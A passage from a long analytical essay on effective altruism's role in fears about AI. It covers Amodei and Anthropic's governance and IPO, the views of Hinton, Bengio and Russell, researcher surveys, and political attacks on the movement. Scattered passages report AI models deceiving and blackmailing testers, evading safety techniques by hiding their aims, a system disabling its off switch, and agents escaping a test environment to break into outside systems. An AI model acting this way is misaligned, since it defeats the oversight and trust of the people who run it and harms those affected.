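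GiveWell estimated that VillageReach prevented a death for about $545 and Stop TB for $150 to $750. But VillageReach mostly saved infants and Stop TB mostly saved adults, and Amodei thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad. By that weighting, Stop TB was the better buy even at $750, which is equivalent to at most $375 per infant. He still gave to VillageReach, after also considering how well each charity carried out its work and how his gift would affect incentives.

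Shultz (2026), a hostile critic, cites the post in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* as proof that Amodei thinks like an effective altruist. He did think like one in 2010, a year before the movement had its name. But the post is about health in poor countries, which Amodei wrote had always been his focus, and he had been giving to such causes since 2006, before GiveWell existed. GiveWell influenced where he gave, but it can't have made him fear AI, because it wasn't recommending AI charities and he was one of the sceptics in the 2011 phone call with Tallinn.

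### The ties and the denials

Dario Amodei also signed the Giving What We Can pledge early, reportedly as its 43rd member. Another early signatory was Amanda Askell, a philosopher who shapes the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Amodei later shared a house with Holden Karnofsky. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Daniela lived there too while she and Karnofsky were engaged.

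| Person | Documented ties | What they have said |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | GiveWell donor, early signatory of the pledge, technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's housemate | In 2023: not an effective altruist, but "very sympathetic to a lot of it" |
| Daniela Amodei | Married to Karnofsky; their 2017 wedding website said both were "excited about effective altruism" | In 2025: "I don't identify with that terminology", which she thought "a bit of an outdated term" |
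| Amanda Askell | Early signatory of the pledge, formerly married to William MacAskill | In 2025: has met effective altruists at Anthropic, but the movement is "not a theme of the organization" |

Dario Amodei's denial fits the record well. He admitted to sympathy with effective altruism, and someone can give to GiveWell's charities and live with its co-founder without accepting the whole philosophy.

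His sister's answer to *Wired* is harder to defend. She also said she was "not the expert" on effective altruism, although she is married to one of the people who built it. The term is not outdated either, since the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew by about a quarter that year. She may well have stopped thinking of herself as an effective altruist after 2017, but in that case it would have been more informative to say that she used to be one.

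Both siblings had reasons to distance themselves from effective altruism. The collapse of FTX had disgraced the label, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Trump's allies were casting Dario Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". The siblings' denials are therefore weak evidence of what they believe, and also of a cover-up, since almost any executive would have avoided the label by then.

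Other people at Anthropic have been more open. Ben Mann, sometimes listed as another co-founder, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Those 30 are still a small share of the company, which had over 5,000 employees by November.

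### Leaving OpenAI

Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were neglecting safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman didn't get on. The founders also thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products, a complaint that people now make about Anthropic.

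Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. Some of the early funding came from the same circles. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round in 2021, ten years after Amodei had told him that the danger from AI he hoped to prevent might not exist. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested $500 million in 2022, and after going bankrupt it sold most of that stake for $884 million to repay customers.

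These investors probably made Anthropic possible in its first year, when it had no product and wanted to spend heavily on research. Their investments can't explain why its founders feared AI, since the founders had already left OpenAI over safety. Tallinn's worry about AI came from Yudkowsky, so his investment ties Anthropic to the rationalists as much as to effective altruism.

### The trust and its changing members

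Anthropic's founders set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial interest in the company power over it. The trust's members hold no shares and can elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors normally answer only to stockholders, but AI could badly harm people who own no stock and have signed no contract.

All five of the original trustees had some connection to the movement or its funders:

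- Zach Robinson ran Effective Ventures' American charity and now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported.
- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky and Amodei.
- Jason Matheny headed RAND, whose work on AI policy Open Philanthropy funded.

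Only Shah, who chairs the trust, was still a trustee in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, Anthropic listed the other members as Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, another think tank that Open Philanthropy has funded, but his career has been in foreign policy. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company, so effective altruists could lose most of these seats without being voted out.

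The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Large enough majorities of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the safety commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees could together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That description is fair, since the trustees include a central banker and a judge but no AI researcher.

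The trust also wouldn't prevent a repeat of what happened at OpenAI in 2023. The trustees could appoint directors who dismissed Dario Amodei, but they couldn't make his employees stay.

### What Amodei is afraid of

Amodei has not published a long account of how he changed his mind about AI, as Karnofsky has. He moved from biology into AI research between the sceptical phone call of 2011 and early 2015, when he commented on Altman's essays about the danger. At the Chinese company Baidu, he worked on speech recognition and saw the systems keep improving as engineers made them larger and gave them more data. That would have given him a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, regardless of who his friends were.

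Amodei's friends may also have influenced him. But Karnofsky was revising his own views in those years, and Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy on the technology. Since they shared a household, they could have influenced each other, and if anything, this suggests that Karnofsky learned about machine learning from Amodei.

In 2016 Amodei and five other researchers, including Christiano and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example is a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking them, or disable its vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. It might also experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket. The researchers call such failures accidents and argue that studying them doesn't require invoking superintelligence, which they say tends to make the discussion speculative.

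This argument doesn't depend on effective altruism's ethics, since anyone has reason to keep a wet mop away from a socket. But the authors thanked Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord for comments, so they had certainly talked to effective altruists. They were also trying to persuade machine-learning researchers who disliked talk of doom, so they would have left out the far future even if it was their motive.

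Amodei had no such need for caution in January 2026, when he published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines the sudden appearance of a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use its citizens to make biological weapons, or a dictator might use them to take over the world. Even if the country was peaceful, it might put everyone else out of work.

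Dario Amodei is less persuaded by the classic argument for doom. He doubts that one can deduce from first principles that a powerful AI will seek power, as the simplest versions of instrumental convergence suggest. He fears AI because models are strange and hard to predict, and have already deceived and blackmailed people in tests. His fear is closer to an engineer's worry about an unreliable machine than to Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and it is easier to revise, since better tests could reduce it.

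The essay doesn't multiply probabilities by trillions of future people, and the risk to people alive today is large enough that it doesn't need to. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million to two billion lives.

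The essay gives mostly political reasons for what people owe each other. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that Amodei writes that the rich have an "obligation" to help because concentrated wealth could "break society". Singer would agree about the obligation, but so would Andrew Carnegie, who wrote in 1889 that a man who dies rich dies disgraced.

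The company's official language reflects effective altruism more clearly. Anthropic's first stated value is to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", and its legal purpose is to develop AI for humanity's "long-term benefit". The first is close to a definition of longtermism. Companies choose such phrases partly because few people object to them, but most companies would not have used the word "maximize".

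Dario Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors learned to treat much better only a few years later. Amodei has said that this is why he gets angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to hold technology back. His father's death also helps to explain why he wants to build AI even though he puts the risk of catastrophe as high as 25%.

### Building what they fear

Anthropic's founders assume that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do. They add that making it safe requires research on the most advanced models, which are very expensive, so a safety laboratory has to sell products. If the laboratory does well, other companies will copy its precautions to compete for staff and customers. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

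Altman had used the first premise in 2015 to argue that someone other than Google should build AI. Six years later Anthropic's founders applied it to OpenAI. Their case was better than his in one respect, because by 2021 researchers could study large language models, and many of the faults in those models don't appear in small ones.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and has worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that a company at the frontier of AI, unlike an outside group, can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, try out rules that governments might later impose on everyone, and find out what the newest systems can do. One such safety measure is a filter that stops users from tricking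 a model into giving dangerous help.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race. Each good model it releases pushes its rivals to release a better one sooner, which leaves everyone less time for safety. People who make this objection often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company that joins becomes part of the problem. Every company would prefer that all of them slowed down, but each gains by going fast whatever the others do, so they all go fast.

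Karnofsky disagrees. He says too many of the companies don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care. He expects they would be delighted if Anthropic quit, and would hire its staff. He thinks even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, AI would arrive only slightly later, and in worse hands.

He is probably right about some companies. But Demis Hassabis told his biographer that competition stops him from slowing down, so at least one of Anthropic's main rivals has been run by somebody who describes a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic seems to face the same dilemma and to be racing reluctantly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't slow the development of frontier models on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

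Whether Anthropic makes catastrophe less likely depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the risk would be 20% without the company, and that its research and example cut whatever risk there is by a tenth. If its presence in the race adds two percentage points, the risk becomes 22% × 0.9, or 19.8%, slightly lower than without Anthropic. If it adds three points, the risk becomes 20.7%, which is higher. In this example, someone would have to measure Anthropic's effect on the race to within a percentage point to know whether founding the company was a good idea.

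Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that he thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He argues that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

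Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thought his skills might be best used there, and because the world seemed to him worse without the company than with it. He admits that he is less sure of this than he would like. He also says he could be right to work there even if the company does more harm than good, as long as his own work helps. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it could also lead many well-meaning people to work for a harmful company.

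Carlsmith thinks the benefits of superintelligence can't currently justify the danger of building it. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else would otherwise build it, and he wants governments and companies to remove that excuse by agreeing that nobody may. He also writes that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone, and that he wishes he were more confident it would do so.

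His move clearly brought ideas from an effective altruist funder into an AI company. But he estimates that he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders. That gap is larger than one would expect if the company had simply adopted effective altruists' fears.

### A warning to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). That valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, but its value had fallen considerably by the end of the month.

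The prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it said people within Anthropic share. It also said that models can increasingly get around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these the wildest risk factors in IPO history. The prospectus's risk section has almost 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Facebook's.

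A risk warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that a company sincerely fears the risk. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, and lawyers tend to list everything because investors can sue over a danger that was left out. Anthropic's leaders had also been saying such things for years, so the warning revealed nothing new about them. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, had the opposite complaint to Mills. He found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and plays down what the company would give up for safety.

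Anthropic has given up some business on principle. In February 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have accepted the government's terms. But the dispute was about how people use AI, and refusing a customer is a different sacrifice from letting a rival get ahead.

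### Who will get the money

All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026 *Forbes* estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company. If they still hold that much and Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, each pledge is worth about $14 billion and the seven together about $100 billion. That would be more than ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in total. Other employees have also pledged shares, and the company has said it will match those gifts.

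Nobody can force the founders to keep such promises, and very rich people often give slowly. But Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's staff mostly to honour theirs.

Much of the money will probably go where effective altruists would send it. Staff who have no time to study charities can leave the choice to GiveWell, or to Coefficient Giving or Longview Philanthropy if they want to fund AI safety. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, the news site that reported this.) Some is going into politics. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety laws, and by March its employees had given about $400,000 to four such candidates.

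Some of the groups that might receive money for AI safety are also supposed to judge Anthropic, which makes funding them awkward. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI laboratories. Groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, expect little from people whose fortunes depend on it.

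This matters even if the donor isn't corrupt. Suppose half of the field's researchers think companies should slow down and half think they should add safeguards and carry on, and Anthropic's staff honestly prefer the second view and fund only people who hold it. Within a few years most paid researchers would hold it too, and outsiders would mistake their agreement for expert judgment. The co-founders' promise only partly reduces their own temptation, since the fifth of each stake they kept would still be worth more than $3 billion. Karnofsky has the same conflict through his marriage, and 80,000 Hours notes that nobody could regard him as independent wherever he worked.

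### The break with former allies

On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

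Hardly anyone thinks Anthropic is the most careless of the AI companies, but a company's share of the danger also depends on how likely it is to build superintelligence first. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting there first and a 20% chance of disaster if it does, it contributes ten percentage points of risk. A reckless rival with a 20% chance of being first and a 40% chance of disaster contributes eight. Anthropic's success has therefore made it more frightening to people who never believed that anyone could build such a machine safely. However, Adler was describing people he knows, and no survey shows how common their opinion is.

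An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company has tried to show that careful development can succeed commercially and to get AI companies to compete on safety. The spokesperson said it remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". There is some evidence for the claim about competition. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. All three companies have kept racing since. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, which the protesters wanted to ban, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

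## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists from outside the movement

Dario Amodei had so many friends in effective altruism that it is hard to tell where his fear of AI came from. By comparison, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton do not call themselves effective altruists, but all three are leading AI scientists who think the technology could cause human extinction. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning.

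### Russell's textbook and *Human Compatible*

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In the last chapter of the first edition, in 1995, they asked what would happen if the field succeeded. Russell says he became alarmed in 2013, a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He began telling audiences then that success would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

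In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the problem of wrong goals to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed goal. He proposes machines that try to give people what they want but start out unsure what that is and learn it from how people behave.

A machine that is unsure whether its plan is good for its owner has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the plan will gain her $50 and a 40% chance that it will lose her $50. Going ahead is worth $10 on average, but letting her look first and switch the machine off if the plan is bad raises the average to $30. The bottle-making system described earlier disabled its switch because it had no such uncertainty. But Russell's machine loses its reason to defer as it grows more confident, or if its owner often presses the switch by mistake.

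### Bengio and ChatGPT

Around 2013, Bengio, who works in Montreal, first came across the idea that AI might destroy humanity. One of his master's students, David Krueger, was very worried about it, but Bengio paid little attention, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. In 2019 he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually but still felt good about his work. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that people would enjoy great benefits long before it became dangerous.

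When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected that OpenAI had mostly added computing power and data. He had spent two years working on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He shortened his forecast for human-level AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

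Bengio found the forecast harder to bear because of his family. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he describes playing with his grandson in January 2023, the boy using his old toys while Bengio used ChatGPT. He told Live Science that he decided to act after thinking about his children's future. In this account, he does not mention the trillions of future people in longtermist arguments.

Bengio's testimony is good evidence because he wrote it within months of the events and it reflects poorly on him. He had known the argument for years but was, in his words, "looking the other way". ChatGPT convinced him that such AI might come soon, and he already knew from Russell that nobody could make it safe. He told Lovely that the conclusion followed like "one plus one equals two". Not everyone who saw the same chatbot agreed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the chance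 of catastrophe as 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%.

### Hinton and the advantage of digital minds

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. One of his worries was that it is hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI, as Prakash (2023) reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*.

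Hinton's new worry came from comparing computers with brains. At Google he had been looking for hardware that would use less power by working more like a brain, and he came to think that ordinary digital computers had a decisive advantage. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. Engineers can train thousands of identical copies on different data and combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what any one of them learned. Hinton told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever one of them had learned, according to IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google*.

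People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to talk, which Bengio says transmits about 39 bits a second. At that speed, reading out a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years. Many of those bits carry little knowledge, so the real difference is smaller, but it is still enormous.

The fast sharing of knowledge between copies of an AI model explains how AI could know more than people, but it gives no reason to expect AI to turn against them. Hinton bases his concern that it might on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as power. He also said, in remarks published by MIT Sloan, that a machine much smarter than its users could get them to "pull levers" for it.

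### What the three think now

In October 2025 all three signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In 2023 Hinton had said he didn't think people should stop developing AI. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, and has suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

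Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. This design resembles the "tool" that Karnofsky proposed in 2012. On Robert Wiblin's podcast, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of disaster was unacceptable to him. Russell wants governments to make developers prove that a system is safe before they release it.

### Borrowed arguments and later grants

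None of the three worked out the argument alone. The third edition of Russell's textbook, published around the end of 2009, refers students to Yudkowsky and Omohundro, so Russell knew their work before 2013, when he says he became alarmed. But he had been studying how machines can infer goals from behaviour since the late 1990s, and he often credits Wiener with the point about giving machines the wrong goals.

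Hinton had discussed the danger with Bostrom at a scientific meeting, which Khatchadourian describes in his 2015 profile of Bostrom. Hinton said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He also made the comparison with a mother and her baby. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had also listed copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds. Hinton seems to have reached that point through his own work on hardware, but he already knew the wider argument before 2023. He had changed his mind mainly about how soon the danger would come.

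Effective altruists funded the work of two of the three scientists, Russell and Bengio. Open Philanthropy helped start Russell's Berkeley centre in 2016, three years after he became alarmed about AI. In 2017 it gave Bengio's institute $2.4 million for AI safety research, but he remained unworried for another five years, so the grant doesn't explain his later change of mind. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn later helped fund his nonprofit, LawZero. Hinton didn't need a grant, because he had sold a company to Google for $44 million.

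### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it, but no major laboratory paused. Bengio told WNYC Studios that the signatories had asked to stop only work on "those very powerful systems", not all AI research. Hinton, who was still at Google, didn't sign.

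The Center for AI Safety took a different approach in May. Open Philanthropy had given it about $5 million the previous November, and it had also received money from FTX. Krueger, who as a student had failed to worry Bengio, proposed a one-sentence statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and made no demands of companies. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their most serious concerns, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

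Hinton's and Bengio's names came first on the one-sentence statement. Russell, Bill Gates, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also signed, as did Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories. LeCun did not sign. Because the statement mentions extinction, these signatures are better evidence of worry than those on the vague letter of 2015. Still, someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could sign it, and so could an executive who had no intention of slowing down.

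Effective altruists' money helped to organise the statement, the best-known display of scientists' concern about AI. That money can't explain why Hinton and Bengio signed, since both had already spoken publicly about the risks. The statement probably mattered more to researchers who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, because they could now point to two Turing Award winners who shared their worries.

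In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

### What surveys of AI researchers have found

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, researchers answered a milder question about which speed of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster. Opinion has probably shifted, but some of the difference may come from the wording.

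The usual reference for the chance of extinction is still an October 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction at random. Nearly all also assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

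| Outcome in question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from any AI cause within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

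The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The answers are not precise forecasts. The median chance given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice that for extinction from AI by any route, which is impossible because the second includes the first. In a separate study, ordinary people's estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. Someone who means "very unlikely" may write 5% because it is a small round number. Skilled forecasters in a 2022 study gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median chance of 0.38%, while the AI experts in the same study gave 3%.

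Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, read the survey's questions and refused to take part. He objected that many of them assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the results would overstate the field's concern.

The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that their invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The median answer was also 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If all of that tenth, about 1,700 people, had answered zero and the other non-respondents had answered like the respondents, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance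 would have fallen from 58% to 53%, and the median would still have been 5%. Dietterich's complaint about the wording is harder to answer than the worry about who replied.

Researchers at University College London asked people what worried them most about AI, without mentioning extinction. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. This is consistent with the earlier survey, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. The London survey had a much lower response rate, about 4%.

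The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Bostrom and Vincent Müller conducted an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, in 2012–13. Half of its respondents saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. People close to effective altruism thus gathered much of the evidence that scientists outside it share their concern. Grace's team published its data, so critics can check the analysis, but they can't rerun the survey with different questions.

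### How the worry would have fared without effective altruism

Hinton and Bengio would probably have become alarmed in 2023 even if effective altruism had never existed. Both already knew the argument for fearing AI, Hinton from Bostrom and Bengio from Russell, and both were reacting to rapid progress in the field. But without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Russell might have written a different book, and Bengio might have seen ChatGPT as a triumph for his field.

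Even ChatGPT exists partly because of the older worry about AI, which had helped persuade Altman and Musk to found OpenAI. Without that worry, some company would eventually have released a similar chatbot, but perhaps not in 2022.

Much practical safety research would certainly exist without the movement, because engineers have always tried to make machines reliable. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as images that cause a program to make errors. But the review covered nearly any work on "robust" machine learning and left out sites such as LessWrong, so it is little help in estimating how many engineers would have worried about extinction without the movement.

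The three scientists are also unrepresentative of their profession, because they are known partly for having changed their minds or raised the alarm. In late 2023 Bengio guessed, laughing, that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from 0.1% to 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Seeing a powerful chatbot evidently did not prompt most of them to look those ideas up. Effective altruists' courses, grants and statements may have influenced such researchers more than they influenced Hinton or Bengio, but nobody has measured how much.

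## The charge that effective altruists manufactured the fear

Effective altruists' grants and statements made it easier for some scientists to voice a fear they already had. Critics go further and say that the movement manufactured the fear and that nobody should take it seriously. Their accusation combines three claims: effective altruists paid for advocacy, the advocacy caused the fear, and the fear is false. There is good evidence of the payments, but it doesn't prove that the advocacy frightened the public, let alone that AI is safe.

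### Sacks and the government's campaign

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the accusation on X in November 2025. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the gap on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

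Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI laws or a halt to development. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She estimates that these donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

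Weiss-Blatt's map supports a serious complaint. A senator might hear the same warning from a think tank, a charity and a fellow in the senator's own office, and mistake it for three independent opinions when one donor funds them all. But her $1 billion figure includes money for studying the risk, so it is not a propaganda budget. Groups can also share a donor and a vocabulary without taking orders from anyone. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs in defence of effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest.

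The government took up the charge in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. According to Scribner, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already attacked the movement in February, when Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of its models. He mocked the movement as "defective altruism" and accused the company of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

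That month a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It names Dario Amodei as a builder of the network and calls his ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". Amodei does have ties to the movement, but when it was forming, he was giving money to fight tuberculosis and telling Tallinn that there might be no bomb to defuse.

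Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, suggests Trump was thinking of the stock market, because chip stocks had plunged after Amodei talked about the need to "pace" AI. Futrelle, who writes for the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, thinks effective altruism has far worse faults than doomerism, but he still calls the government's version a conspiracy theory.

The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded, published a more detailed case in October. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026) begins with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that over 1,200 of its experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, members of Congress introduced bills in response. On 28 July employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter asking for ways to slow automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight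 AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at EA Global in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy. Encode gets money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

People with ties to the movement therefore did help with the letter. Wang's case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is much weaker. It rests on Adler's work for an institute that promotes technological progress and his donation to a political group that gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic. Adler also seems an unlikely secret ally of Anthropic, since he is the former OpenAI researcher who said many of his acquaintances thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

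Wang calls the effort "premeditated". These groups may well have had their plans ready, because advocacy groups prepare for events that will make people listen. But the event was a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, and Wang offers no evidence that any effective altruist arranged it.

### The critics on the left

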